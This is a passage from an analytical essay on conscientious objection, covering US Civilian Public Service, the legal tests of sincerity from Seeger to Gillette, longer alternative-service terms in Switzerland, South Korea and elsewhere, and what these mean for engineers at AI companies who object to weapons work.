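Hershey believed that sincere religious objectors deserved alternative service, and he defended it throughout the war, calling CPS an "experiment in democracy". But he also wanted it to stay small and unnoticed, so he put the camps in remote places and would not let the men do work that looked too attractive, in case more draftees chose it over the army.

Hershey could plausibly have thought that a comfortable programme would not survive in Congress, and he was probably right. When a trustee of a Connecticut training school praised the CPS men who worked there, other employees objected so fiercely that nobody could praise them in public again. A man in Illinois called the objectors near him a "gang of traitors" who would finish the war healthy while others died.

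In 1943 Selective Service approved a Quaker-run unit of 70 men to do relief work in western China, and 250 men enrolled for training in foreign relief. Seven men were already on their way to China that June when Congress passed the Starnes Amendment, a spending-bill rider that banned CPS men from serving overseas. Many of the men saw relief work abroad as the whole point of the programme, and they never regained the chance to do it.

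Because of the secrecy and dull work, some men believed they were digging ditches as a punishment and stopped cooperating. At least 300 left CPS without permission, according to *Prisoners of Conscience* (Woodall, 2026). The six defendants in *Kramer* walked out of an Ohio camp in the summer of 1943, and each received the maximum sentence of five years. The Sixth Circuit called their jobs "comparatively soft work" and compared the men to deserters.

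In October 1942 twelve men at the Big Flats camp in New York went on strike because Selective Service would not insure those who drove trucks on its projects. While the dispute continued, two of the strikers' representatives, Stanley Murphy and Louis Taylor, left the camp. They reached the federal prison at Danbury, Connecticut, in February 1943 and refused food from their first meal there, demanding an end to the conscription of pacifists' labour. After 17 days the prison's medical director recommended feeding them by tube. They ended their hunger strike after 82 days because they thought Selective Service was about to parole prisoners to do hospital and charity work. Selective Service offered less than they had hoped, so they stayed in prison.

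The churches also asked the government to run some camps itself and to pay the men in them. Selective Service opened the camps and gave them a bigger food budget, but it did not pay wages. These camps took men whom the church camps couldn't handle and men who preferred to face the state directly. At the one in Germfask, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, the men's job was to dig duck ponds for a wildlife refuge. According to Michigan Tech, 60 of the camp's 80 men were college graduates. Supervisors enforced few rules, and a sympathetic visitor found filthy washrooms and "almost no project work done".

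### Don DeVault

Don DeVault was a chemist who had published ten research papers. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Willard Libby, who later won a Nobel Prize for radiocarbon dating, and in 1939 he and three other scientists published a paper on using radioactive carbon to study photosynthesis. Seibert (1991), in *Obituary*, remembered him as generous and humble, and recalled that a visitor once mistook him for the janitor because of his brown lab jacket.

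In 1941 he claimed IV-E status but received a temporary deferment, which let him keep teaching and doing research at Stanford. In 1942 the authorities put him in I-A-O, the class for noncombatant soldiers. He refused induction in January 1943 and went to prison that March. In December they paroled him to the government-run CPS camp at Mancos, Colorado, where Roodenko refused to work.

At Mancos, DeVault and another objector, Forrest Leever, began trying to develop antibiotics in their free time. From May to July 1944, DeVault asked his parole officer to move him to a research university. The officer turned him down, and at the end of July DeVault went to Germfask, where he continued his experiments in the evenings. In September he wrote to Hershey to ask for an assignment in chemical research. Kosch refused on Hershey's behalf but said that Selective Service would consider DeVault as a subject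 for medical experiments.

On 27 September DeVault told the camp director that he was "done with this foolishness" and would report for work on penicillin from then on. Each morning, while trucks took the other men out to dig, he stayed in the barracks, where he had built a crude laboratory. On 17 October he gave the director a detailed report of his results. Ten days later the police arrested him. According to *CPS Unit Number 135-01*, a history of the camp, two of the men tried to ring the newspapers, but the operator said she needed the director's permission to connect them. When she called the camp to get it, another objector picked up the phone and gave it. The story reached the *Chicago Tribune*, and the *Washington Post* ran an editorial asking why CPS made so little use of its men's abilities.

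Woodall describes DeVault as one of the men who walked out, but according to the camp's own record, he never left. He did the work he thought he owed the country in the place where the government had put him, and the government prosecuted him for it.

DeVault said he did not mind making sacrifices but objected to their "uselessness", which in his view made the work a penalty for being an objector. He also claimed to speak for several thousand trained men in the same position. That figure was surely too high for a programme of 12,000 with so many farmers in it, but the programme did include skilled men. Eleanor Roosevelt conceded that many of them could be more useful elsewhere, but she thought their consciences ruled out that work. In DeVault's case she was wrong, since he was asking to do it.

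Selective Service could have answered DeVault that the army also put chemists in the infantry and didn't let privates transfer to a laboratory at will. The public might reasonably have seen it as a privilege for an objector to spend the war on his own research while men his age were dying in Normandy. Letting one man choose his assignment would also have made it hard to refuse the next. These are good reasons for paying him no more than a soldier and having someone else approve his project, but it's harder to see why they required him to work on duck ponds. The draft law already allowed deferment for work necessary to the national health, and DeVault had done his research under a deferment in 1941.

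DeVault's case is the closest to an AI engineer's, because both have a scarce skill that is useful for work their consciences allow. An employer who moves an objecting researcher to routine maintenance has technically accommodated her, but she may still conclude, as DeVault did, that she is being punished. Her colleagues will also notice what happens to people who object. DeVault went on to a long career. In the 1960s he showed that electrons in living cells can pass through energy barriers by quantum tunnelling, and he wrote pamphlets against secrecy and war research in universities.

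### The second mile and the charge of complicity

Mennonites in CPS had most of the same grievances, but they protested far less. Their leaders taught them to go the second mile, as Jesus told people to do when a soldier forced them to carry his load for one mile. They believed that by doing more than the state demanded, a Christian turned forced labour into a gift and regained some freedom. The Mennonite Central Committee reserved the right to refuse work that contributed to war, but did not think a nonresistant church should make other demands on Selective Service. One camp paper called CPS a privilege, and after the war some bishops wrote to thank Hershey.

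In 1944 the Mennonite Central Committee agreed to staff a public health project in Mississippi with white men only, because it judged an interracial camp impossible there. Dallas Voran, an educational director in the camps, argued that Mennonites could do more for racial equality by working in Mississippi than by staying away until the terms were right. In 1942, Selective Service had planned to move the Quaker-run Patapsco camp to a town that objected to the camp's one Black member. The other men refused to transfer and gave in only when he asked to go elsewhere.

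The absolutists thought this patience rested on a misunderstanding of CPS. They held that conscription was part of war, since a state that can order a man into a hospital has the same power over him as one that orders him into a tank. In their view, accepting a IV-E classification meant admitting that this power was legitimate. They also thought the churches were doing part of the state's work, because they housed and fed drafted men, kept discipline and reported on them to an agency led by a general. Arthur Brown, a former textile worker who walked out, called CPS "Slave Labor" and said its religious board was "100% in favor of slavery". Others argued that a government fighting for freedom abroad was teaching men at home to obey orders without thinking. Agard Bailey, an army colonel's son whom the government paroled from prison into CPS, asked to go back because he thought prison work was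 more important.

Calling Civilian Public Service slavery is an overstatement. The men had asked for the classification, and in *Atherton v. United States* (1949) the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of 21 men from a California camp, reasoning that a country that could conscript soldiers without pay could also conscript civilians without pay. The ruling answers the constitutional objection but not the moral one, because the absolutists also denied that the country had the right to conscript soldiers.

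They were right about the churches' position, though, as Kosch had said. By taking on the management, the churches had to hear angry men's complaints without the power to grant what the men wanted, which was usually wages or a better job. The Mennonites could accept this because most of the men in their camps agreed with them, and because they had never expected the state to share their values. Richard Hunter, a Methodist in a Mennonite camp, first doubted that such uncomplaining men had convictions of their own. He later turned down the chance to stay in a Methodist hospital unit so that he could go back to the Mennonites, among whom he was happy to feel like an outsider. The Quakers ran the most varied camps, with members of the War Resisters League and men of no religion, and had trouble as a result. In March 1946 AFSC withdrew from CPS, frustrated by its punitive side and by the struggles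 of the men in its care.

Any organization that offers to run a refusal scheme for someone else, such as a union at an AI company, would face the same problem. If it vets claims and assigns substitute projects but cannot decide what the projects are, its members will hold it responsible for the employer's decisions.

The absolutists had no workable alternative to offer in 1940, since Congress had refused complete exemption. Paul Albrecht, a Mennonite who spent three years in CPS, wrote in January 1946 that the churches should admit, and then repeat, that CPS had been "the best thing that could be worked out on short notice".

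### Paid work from 1952

When the draft resumed in 1948, Congress at first excused objectors from service altogether. It ended this exemption in 1951, during the Korean War, and from July 1952 objectors owed two years of civilian work that served the national health, safety or interest. They worked in ordinary jobs, mostly in hospitals, for ordinary wages. Draft boards had to approve the employer, which could be a public body or a non-profit organisation. In 1955 a man classified as an objector at his own request argued that a mental hospital did not meet the standard. The court in *Thomas Walter Pomorski v. United States* replied that caring for the mentally ill was in the national interest whether the institution was local, state or national.

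This fixed most of what had gone wrong in CPS. The men earned wages, so they could support their families and the churches no longer had to raise millions of dollars. The churches also no longer had to manage camps for Selective Service. The men lived in cities, among the people Hershey had tried to hide them from. They could also go abroad, and some Mennonites built houses for refugees in West Germany. A chemist like DeVault could have looked for a laboratory job that his board would accept, instead of waiting for Kosch to assign him one.

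Draft boards still decided who was sincere, and the law still excluded anyone who objected only to a particular war. Absolutists still went to prison. Some objectors also missed the company of the camps, because a man working alone in a city hospital had nobody with him who shared his reasons for being there.

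## How a claim of conscience is tested

After 1952 an American objector could spend his two years earning wages in a city hospital, so a man with no scruples about war had more reason to claim them. Every state that excuses objectors faces the risk of false claims. Officials can question each claimant and judge whether he is sincere, or they can admit everyone who asks and make the substitute service so long or unpleasant that only a sincere man would choose it. CPS combined the two methods. Draft boards questioned the claimants, and the men who passed worked without pay.

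### From church membership to personal belief

Under the draft laws of 1864 and 1917, officials judged a claim of conscience by the man's church membership, which they could easily check. In December 1917, the Secretary of War told the army to accept "personal scruples against war" as well.

The 1940 Act dropped the rule that an objector had to belong to a peace church, so boards had to judge each man's own beliefs. According to The National WWII Museum, membership was usually still required. Many boards can't have insisted on it, because the men in CPS came from more than 220 denominations.

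The Act required "religious training and belief". In 1948 Congress defined this as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being involving duties higher than any owed to other people, and excluded "essentially political, sociological, or philosophical views or a merely personal moral code".

Daniel Seeger was denied exemption under this definition. He came from a devout Catholic home, had studied Quaker beliefs closely and gave his spare time to the American Friends Service Committee. On his form he said he would rather leave the existence of a Supreme Being open than answer yes or no, and he professed "a religious faith in a purely ethical creed". The authorities accepted that he was sincere but turned him down solely because his belief did not involve a Supreme Being, and a court convicted him of refusing induction.

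In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for Seeger, holding that a sincere belief qualifies if it fills the same place in a man's life as God does in a conventional believer's. The Court also separated two questions that draft boards tended to mix up. A board may not ask whether a belief is true, or reject it as incomprehensible. It must decide whether the man truly holds the belief, which the Court called a question of fact.

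Elliott Welsh crossed out the words "my religious training and" on his form and said he had formed his views by reading history and sociology. He also wrote to his board that the military wasted human and material resources, which sounds more like politics than religion. He was sentenced to three years in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). Four justices concluded that purely moral or ethical beliefs count as religious if a man holds them with the strength of traditional religious convictions. They excluded only people whose beliefs are not deep and people whose objection rests solely on "policy, pragmatism, or expediency", so strong political opinions did not disqualify a man who also had a moral objection.

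Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote for Welsh but thought his colleagues had misread the statute, because Congress had plainly meant belief in God. He voted for Welsh because a law that excused believers and punished equally sincere unbelievers would breach the constitutional ban on establishing a religion, and he preferred widening the exemption to abolishing it. Harlan seems right about the wording. Congress had explicitly excluded philosophical views and personal moral codes, and the other four justices who sided with Welsh had to interpret those exclusions so narrowly that they had almost no effect.

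In *Clay v. United States* (1971), the boxer Muhammad Ali's case, the Court summed up what a claimant had to show. He had to oppose war in any form, his opposition had to come from religious training and belief in the broad sense of *Seeger* and *Welsh*, and he had to be sincere. By 1972 there were more than 130 exemptions for every 100 men inducted, according to Quaker Voice, and most of those who sought them were not religious or belonged to churches that were not pacifist. The rulings were only part of the reason, as the war was also unpopular and the army was drafting fewer men.

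Boards could look up a church's creed, but they now had to judge a man like Welsh, who had none, by what he said and how he had lived.

### How the military judges its own members

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, so almost all claims now come from volunteers. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, recruits sign a statement when they join saying they have no objection to war. Claimants therefore have to show that they have changed their minds, and that they now oppose all war, not just the current one.

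The Department of Defense's instruction on conscientious objectors, which dates from 2017, sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant writes an account of the belief, how it developed and when it became incompatible with military service. The form also asks for every school attended, every job held and the religion of both parents.
2. A chaplain interviews the applicant and reports on their sincerity. The conversation is not confidential. A mental health professional also examines them.
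3. An investigating officer from outside the applicant's chain of command holds an informal hearing, with testimony under oath. The applicant can bring witnesses and, at their own expense, a lawyer.
4. The officer makes a recommendation, the applicant may answer it, and the file goes up the chain of command. If the military refuses the claim, it has to give reasons.

The applicant must prove the claim by "clear and convincing evidence". Under an Air Force rule reproduced by the GI Rights Hotline, a telephone service for troops, this means showing that the claim is highly probable or reasonably certain. An applicant whose belief is moral rather than religious must also show that it is the "primary controlling force" in their life.

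Bill Galvin spent 26 years counselling objectors at the Center on Conscience and War, a non-profit organisation that churches founded in 1940. He asks how anyone can prove what they believe. The military examines conduct, on the theory that a deep conviction will show in how a person lives. This works for a sailor who has been attending Quaker meetings for two years, but it works badly for one who changed his mind last month.

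Officers also tend to distrust claims filed as a war begins. Tahan Jones, a Marine reservist, applied in October 1990, three years after joining and two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. An investigating officer preliminarily found him insincere. *Objectors' Sincerity Doubted* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the military had the same doubt about 1,700 applicants. The suspicion is reasonable, but war is also when a reservist who joined to pay for college first has to think seriously about killing someone.

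The same thing is happening in 2026. Since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, almost every caller to the Center has brought up the bombing of a girls' school on the first day, which killed at least 165 civilians (Lonsdorf and Bowman, 2026, *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse*). The Center took on more than 80 new clients that March. *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* (Mann-Shafir, 2026) puts the number of new clients at over 100 by May, compared with about 50 in a normal year. By August the Center was working with 140 applicants (The Daily Beast, *Shock Military Exodus Under Pentagon Pete Exposed*). *Calls to military hotline hit record* (De La Garza, 2026) reports that calls have averaged about 320 a month since March, up from about 150. The War Horse gave the usual figure in 2025 as 200 to 250, so the rise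 may be smaller than De La Garza's figures suggest.

All these numbers come from groups that help objectors, and they count people asking for help. The military's decisions will take months or longer. The available Army figures are older and very small:

| Year | Army applications | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, the highest since 2001 | 74 | 39 approved |
| 2024 | 6 decided | 5 approved, 1 denied |

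The Center's director estimates that about 99 per cent of the applicants it helps succeed, according to Dawn's *Conscientious objections to war rise sharply in US* (2026). The Army's success rate in 2005 was only 53 per cent. One explanation for the gap is that counsellors do much of the screening before anyone applies. Steve Woolford, who answers the hotline, told Lonsdorf and Bowman that many callers would defend the country but distrust how the government is using the military now. He talks to them about reassignment or a medical discharge instead of a claim of conscience.

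Counselling also teaches people how to present a claim. Joy Metzler, an Air Force engineer, came to oppose war because of Gaza and left the service as a conscientious objector in 2025. Her advisers told her not to get drawn into arguments about the Second World War, because such questions could weaken an applicant's case. She appears sincere and the advice was sensible, but it would have been just as useful to someone making a false claim.

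The military procedure also burdens applicants. Metzler spent eight months on her application and owes the Air Force more than $150,000 for her education. But applying can bring an immediate benefit. Under the instruction, commanders should, as far as is practicable, give applicants the duties that conflict least with their beliefs, though applicants must still obey orders to transfer. But Galvin told Lonsdorf and Bowman that several people had avoided imminent deployment to the Middle East by quickly filing a short statement. Anyone afraid of being sent there could do the same, which gives officers another reason to distrust late claims.

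### Longer service in place of a hearing

Until 2009, a committee in Switzerland heard each man who wanted civilian service and decided whether his conflict of conscience was credible. Now he demonstrates it by agreeing to serve 1.5 times as many days as he had left to do in the army, according to the Swiss government's *Amendment to the Civilian Service Act*. SwissCommunity's *Civilian service is going strong while the army takes a hit* reports that a full term is 368 days instead of 245.

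Applications for Swiss civilian service rose 270 per cent to 7,213 in 2009, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Sélection d'articles sur la politique suisse*. That implies about 1,950 the year before. Swissinfo's *Civilian service victim of own popularity* reported that the government had expected only about a third as many, and that one application in six came from an army recruit.

Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of the new applicants were pretending. Some were probably sincere men who had dreaded the committee or expected it to reject them. Others may have preferred working in a hospital to serving in the army. One man who worked in a clinic told SwissCommunity that he loved the experience, and the extra 123 days would hardly have put him off. A longer term measures how strongly a man prefers civilian work to the army, which depends on his conscience but also on his opinion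 of army life and his plans for the following year.

In June 2026 Swiss voters approved tighter access to civilian service by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent (Le News, *Swiss vote to restrict civilian-service alternative for young men*, 2026). EBCO, a European organisation of conscientious objectors, has described proposals to bring back the hearing and to lengthen the term to 200 per cent or more for some men. If a state tests claims of conscience only by making civilian service burdensome, it can respond to the service's popularity only by increasing the burden.

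In South Korea, an objector has to convince a panel that examines his beliefs and then serve 36 months, twice as long as an army conscript. Until 2018 the courts sent most objectors to prison, usually for 18 months. That year the Constitutional Court ruled that the country had to offer an alternative, and since 2020 objectors have lived and worked in prisons, doing jobs such as cooking and maintenance. They earn pay and get leave, but their term is twice the usual prison sentence under the old system. In 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld these terms by five votes to four.

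### When the longer term becomes a punishment

The UN Human Rights Committee, which requires alternative service not to be punitive, has changed its position on how long that service may last. In 1990 it considered a complaint from Järvinen, a Finn who had to do 16 months of civilian service when most conscripts served eight. Finland had lengthened the term when it stopped examining applicants' convictions, and the committee accepted the longer term as a practical way of running the system.

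Nine years later it decided the opposite in the case of Frédéric Foin, a French objector who had left his post at a nature reserve after one year of a two-year term. French soldiers served one year. The committee said that a state could justify a longer term by the nature of the work or the special training it needed. It rejected France's main justification, that doubling the term was the only way to test whether a man was sincere.

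European bodies have also objected to civilian service that lasts much longer than military service. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a treaty on social and economic rights, found Finland in breach because civilian service lasted more than twice as long as most conscripts served, according to CO Guide's *Service required to replace military service*. Finnish soldiers served 180, 270 or 362 days depending on their role, so 395 days of civilian service was 2.2 times the shortest term but only 1.5 times the middle one. The committee based its comparison on what most conscripts served, and it noted that the situation had changed when more than half were serving at least 270 days. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Armenia, which had required 42 months of civilian service, partly under military supervision, compared with 24 months in the army. The court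 thought the difference in length was bound to deter people and contained an element of punishment.

| Country | Army term | Civilian term | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (1990) | 8 months | 16 months | 2.0 | UN committee: allowed |
| France (1999) | 12 months | 24 months | 2.0 | UN committee: discrimination |
| Finland (early 2000s) | 180 days for most | 395 days | 2.2 | European committee: breach |
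| Armenia (2017) | 24 months | 42 months | 1.75 | European court: violation |
| South Korea (2024) | 18 months | 36 months | 2.0 | National court: allowed |
| Switzerland | 245 days | 368 days | 1.5 | No ruling on the present term known |

These decisions still allow alternative service to last somewhat longer than military service. Soldiers sleep in barracks and may have to risk their lives, so a state can argue that equal terms would burden them more. The Swiss term might be upheld on that argument. But Switzerland officially justifies the extra days by saying they demonstrate a man's conscience, which is very close to the reason the UN committee rejected in Foin's case.

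### An invented example

Suppose a country drafts 1,000 men for 12 months each. Twenty are sincere objectors and 49 others would pretend to be. Hearings that pass 90 per cent of the sincere men and 20 per cent of the pretenders would admit 18 sincere men and about 10 pretenders. Now suppose that abolishing the hearings and doubling the term of civilian service would also leave 10 pretenders.

| | Hearing, 12 months | No hearing, 24 months |
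|---|---|---|
| Sincere men admitted | 18 | 20 |
| Sincere men refused | 2 | 0 |
| Pretenders admitted | about 10 | about 10 |
| Extra months that sincere men serve | 0 | 240 |

The army loses roughly the same number of men either way. With hearings, two sincere men have to fight or go to prison. With the double term, nobody faces that choice, but all 20 sincere men serve an extra year because other people might lie. Someone who thinks imprisoning a man for his conscience is far worse than wasting his time should prefer the double term. The South Korean system would turn away two sincere men and also make the other 18 serve the extra year.

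Both sets of numbers are less certain than they look in the table. No one can measure how often a hearing is right, because that would require some other way of knowing who is sincere. If a war became unpopular and the number of pretenders doubled to 98, the same hearing would admit about 20 of them, and they would be most of the men it admitted.

Whether a double term leaves only 10 pretenders depends on what the men are avoiding. In peacetime, a pretender may prefer a year in a barracks to two years in a hospital. In wartime, two years of safe work is much better than the front, so many more men would pretend unless the government made civilian service close to unbearable. Burden is therefore least reliable as a test in wartime, when the army most needs men. Hearings don't have quite this weakness, although a frightened man will also prepare his story more carefully.

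### What would count at work

An AI company that excused objectors would probably attract few pretenders, because an engineer who leaves a weapons project usually moves to another project at the same salary and may lose interesting work or a promotion. Suppose that 20 engineers in 1,000 are sincere and only two are pretending, perhaps because they dislike the team. A hearing that judged 90% of each group correctly would turn away two sincere engineers and catch, on average, fewer than two pretenders. A company might reasonably decide to accept engineers' claims without a hearing.

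If the dispute reaches a court, the engineer first has to show that her belief is a kind the law protects. What the employer must then do for her is a separate question. The United States, Britain and Germany define protected belief differently.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers from discriminating on the basis of religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, borrowed its definition of religion from Seeger and Welsh. The definition covers moral or ethical beliefs about right and wrong that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views. The commission's guidance excludes social, political and economic philosophies and personal preferences. Some federal courts have been stricter. In 2017 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine because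 he thought it might do more harm than good. The court held that this was a single opinion about medicine and not part of a comprehensive system of belief.

Britain protects "philosophical belief" alongside religion. The leading case is *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the head of sustainability at a property company claimed that his employer had dismissed him for his beliefs about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify and set out five criteria:

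- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and not an opinion that rests on the present state of information.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and the fundamental rights of others.

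German courts protect any serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person feels so bound by that they could not act against it without serious distress of conscience. They do not examine the system of thought behind the decision. The Munich labour court (ArbG München, 2026), in *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"*, applied this test to a tram driver. The city's transport company had painted one tram in camouflage to advertise careers in the army, and the driver, a recognised conscientious objector since 1993, said he could not drive it in good conscience. The judges examined whether his conflict was real but not whether he was right to feel it, because German courts do not review the weight a person gives to a matter of conscience. They concluded that it was real, largely because he had asked management for a solution months before he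 was due to drive the tram. He still lost when they weighed his conflict against the company's interests, and an appeal is pending.

An engineer with no religion might accept that countries need armies and happily write software for military supply lines, but believe that no machine should ever decide to kill a person. Her employer might then assign her to a system that would make that decision.

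In the United States she has an arguable case. Her belief concerns right and wrong, and the commission's definition does not require her to believe in a god or belong to a church. She would have to show that she holds the belief as firmly as a devout person holds a religious one, perhaps by pointing to jobs she has turned down or years of involvement in the issue. Her political opinions should not defeat the claim if she also has a moral objection. In a court that follows the Third Circuit she would probably fail, because a single conviction about one kind of weapon is not a comprehensive system. A draft board would also refuse her, since she does not object to all war.

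She would have a better chance in Britain, where most of DeepMind's objectors work. Killing is a weighty subject, and a single conviction can qualify even if it is not part of a wider philosophy. The harder requirement is that her conviction be a belief rather than an opinion. If she objects because today's systems often mistake civilians for soldiers, her employer can answer that this is a view about current technology, which a better system would change. If she thinks that only a person who can bear responsibility for a death may choose to cause it, better accuracy would not address her objection, and she probably qualifies. An engineer who objects that a particular contract lacks safeguards would have more trouble.

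Germany's definition of conscience suits the engineer best. It doesn't require a comprehensive belief system, and a court would not ask whether she is right about machines. The court would want evidence that she feels bound by her conscience, so she should raise her objection before the work begins, as the tram driver did. She must also specify which of her duties conflict with her conscience. That is easy if her job is to train software that selects targets. If she is improving a general-purpose model that the army will also use, she may not be able to say where her objection begins.

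## Objecting to one war or one use rather than to all force

An engineer who objects only to autonomous weapons does not qualify for exemption under the American draft rule, because she does not oppose "war in any form". Two men who objected to the Vietnam War but not to all wars asked the U.S. Supreme Court to extend the exemption to people like them. The Court refused in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), and its opinion is still the most careful defence of requiring objectors to oppose all war.

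### Gillette and Negre

A court convicted Guy Gillette for refusing to report for induction. He said he would fight to defend the country, or in a peacekeeping war under the United Nations, but he thought the war in Vietnam was unjust and could not serve while it lasted.

Louis Negre was already a soldier when he decided he could not fight in Vietnam. He had gone to Catholic schools in California and had doubts about the war when the army drafted him, but he chose to hear the army's reasons before taking a stand. By the end of infantry training he had concluded that going would violate everything his religion had taught him. The army refused to discharge him, and he disobeyed the order to ship out. A court-martial acquitted him, and he then asked the federal courts to order his discharge.

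The rule was the only obstacle for both men, since nobody disputed that their objections were sincere and religious in the broad sense of *Seeger*.

The law exempted a man "opposed to participation in war in any form", and the Court took "in any form" to describe the war. The phrase could also describe the participation, which would exempt a man who refused every role in Vietnam, including a medic's, even if he would fight in another war. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, rejected that reading. The same section offered objectors noncombatant service, he reasoned, so Congress can't have meant to exempt only men who refused every role. A claimant could be willing to defend himself or his family, but not to fight in an actual war between states. In an earlier case the justices had also accepted a Jehovah's Witness who was prepared to fight in a holy war without earthly weapons.

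The two men also argued that the law favoured some religions over others, since members of a church that distinguishes just from unjust wars cannot object to all wars. Marshall took this seriously but thought Congress had neutral reasons for the line it drew, most of them concerning fairness. An objection to one war could rest on almost anything, and in a footnote he listed some possibilities, including whether the war is defensive or legal, who the enemy and the allies are, where the fighting is, and "whether certain weapons should be used at all". Draft boards would have to separate conscientious objection from ordinary political dissent based on the same facts. A ceasefire or a change of strategy could suddenly remove the objection. If two men had the same complaint, the better educated or better advised one would probably win, and if the public saw boards choosing arbitrarily, it might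 become cynical about serving.

Marshall did not adopt the government's broadest argument, that individuals should not overrule a democratic decision to fight. He noted that it would justify denying exemptions to everyone, including pacifists, because a country that goes to war has rejected their view too. He also wrote that it would not have been unreasonable for Congress to exempt objectors to particular wars. The Court therefore left the question to legislatures.

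Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, relied in Negre's case on a brief by John Noonan, a Catholic scholar. Noonan explained that a Catholic has a duty to fight in just wars and to refuse unjust ones, and must judge for himself whether a war is just. A Quaker who followed his church's teaching would be exempt, but Negre had to go to Vietnam even though he followed the teaching of his own church. Douglas also repeated a student's question to a Senate committee, which asked whether its members would have let themselves be drafted if America had entered the Second World War on Hitler's side. Under the rule in *Gillette*, a man who would have fought against Hitler but not for him has no claim to exemption.

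### Whether soldiers answer for their war

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who taught at Salamanca in the sixteenth century, held that a subject convinced that a war is unjust must not serve in it, even if his prince commands him, because "no one can authorize the killing of an innocent person". He knew that subjects rarely have the prince's information, and he let them follow orders in doubtful cases. But he thought the evidence of injustice could be so plain that ignorance would not excuse them.

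In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that leaders are responsible for starting a war and soldiers only for how they fight it. He gave soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill one another because they usually know little, have little choice, and threaten each other. On this view, Negre could have gone to Vietnam without doing wrong, as long as he spared civilians.

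Jeff McMahan argued against this in *Killing in War* (2009). A man who defends himself against an unjust attack keeps his right to life, so the attackers wrong him if they kill him. Similarly, a bank robber who shoots a guard can't plead self-defence just because the guard drew a gun. McMahan allowed that ignorance and pressure may excuse a soldier for fighting on the wrong side, but they don't make it permissible for him to fight. A soldier who has worked out that his war is unjust no longer has the excuse of ignorance.

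The political philosopher David Estlund offered a partial defence of obedience. A jailer may rightly hold a prisoner he privately thinks innocent if the trial was fair, because somebody has to settle such questions and the court did so honestly. Estlund thought a soldier could owe the same deference to a democracy that had made an honest mistake about a war. This is a good argument, but it fails when the soldier believes his government has lied, as many objectors to the Vietnam and Iraq wars believed.

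McMahan seems right about the killing, but the case for exempting selective objectors does not depend on that. Governments exempt pacifists even though they don't think pacifism is true. They do so because forcing a man to do what he believes is murder is a terrible thing to do to him, and Negre believed that fighting in Vietnam was murder, just as a Quaker would have.

The arguments in this debate do not all apply equally to engineers. An engineer has more freedom than a conscript and more time to read about a war before she contributes to it, so ignorance and pressure excuse her less. But she is further from the killing and often cannot find out what her work will do.

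### The Court's reasons tested

Marshall was right that selective claims are harder to sort. A pacifist's claim doesn't depend on events in a particular war, while someone who objects to one war will cite the same bombing raids and broken promises as someone who merely dislikes the president. But draft boards already had to do some of this sorting. Elliott Welsh had complained to his board about wasted resources, and the Court still found that his objection rested on moral beliefs. Conduct is evidence of sincerity in both kinds of claim. Negre waited to hear the army's arguments and then risked a court-martial, which people with a passing political opinion seldom do.

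Educated claimants do have an advantage, but selective objection would not create it. Counsellors already coach pacifists, and anyone who has to explain a conviction to officials does better with practice.

A state could handle changing events by exempting a man from one war and calling on him for the next. An objector who would return to duty once the bombing stopped is not insincere, because he would be applying the same principle to different facts.

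The majority's best argument in *Gillette v. United States* was that the two men asked for too much. Both wanted release from all military duty because they objected to one war. Marshall asked why an objection to Vietnam, or to one aspect of that war, should free a man from work only remotely connected to the fighting, and neither man had an answer. This argument doesn't apply to an engineer who asks to be taken off one project and will do any other.

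She also avoids the problem behind the footnote on weapons. The objector Marshall described had a particular complaint, perhaps about napalm, and concluded from it that the whole war was wrong. The Court doubted that anyone could judge whether he sincerely held that conclusion. Someone who refuses to work on napalm itself doesn't need to reach that conclusion, so her claim is narrower than Gillette's and, in this respect, easier to judge.

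The Court mentioned the army's need for men only in passing. An unpopular war would certainly produce more selective objectors than pacifists. But by 1972 exemptions outnumbered inductions even without an exemption for selective objectors, and many probably went to men whose real objection was to Vietnam but who had learned to describe it as an objection to all war. Gillette told his board that he would fight in other wars, and was denied an exemption because of it.

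Marshall held that Congress could treat an objection to all killing in war as "distinct enough and intense enough" to deserve special treatment. Such an objection is distinct, but the opinion gives no reason to think it is more intense than an objection to one war.

### Britain, Australia and Israel

Britain's 1939 conscription law did not require conscientious objectors to oppose every war, so tribunals could accept someone who objected only to the Second World War. Some tribunals registered socialists who saw the war as a struggle between empires, while others dismissed the same argument as political. This looks like the inconsistency Marshall feared, but American draft boards were also very inconsistent under a rule that required objection to all war.

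The tribunals dealt with about 59,000 claims during the war, and decided them as follows:

| Decision | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt without conditions | 3,577 | 6% |
| Exempt if he did approved civilian work | 28,720 | 49% |
| Noncombatant service only | 14,691 | 25% |
| Claim refused | 12,204 | 21% |

The figures do not separate selective objectors from the rest, so they cannot be used to count them. But a looser rule did not keep many men out of the army. About 2% of the men who registered in October 1939 claimed to be objectors, and the share dropped well below 1% after France fell. The country was then in obvious danger, which presumably made it harder to object on the merits of the war.

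Australia has gone furthest in writing selective objection into law. Since 1992 its Defence Act has exempted from conscription people whose conscientious beliefs do not allow them to take part in "a particular war or particular warlike operations". The belief must be a fundamental conviction about right and wrong, religious or not, that the person feels bound by and is likely to keep. A tribunal decides whether a person qualifies. The exemption covers only the war in question, which addresses Marshall's worry about scope. But Australia has not conscripted anyone since 1972, so no tribunal has applied the rule. The exemption also does not protect volunteers, who now make up Australia's whole army.

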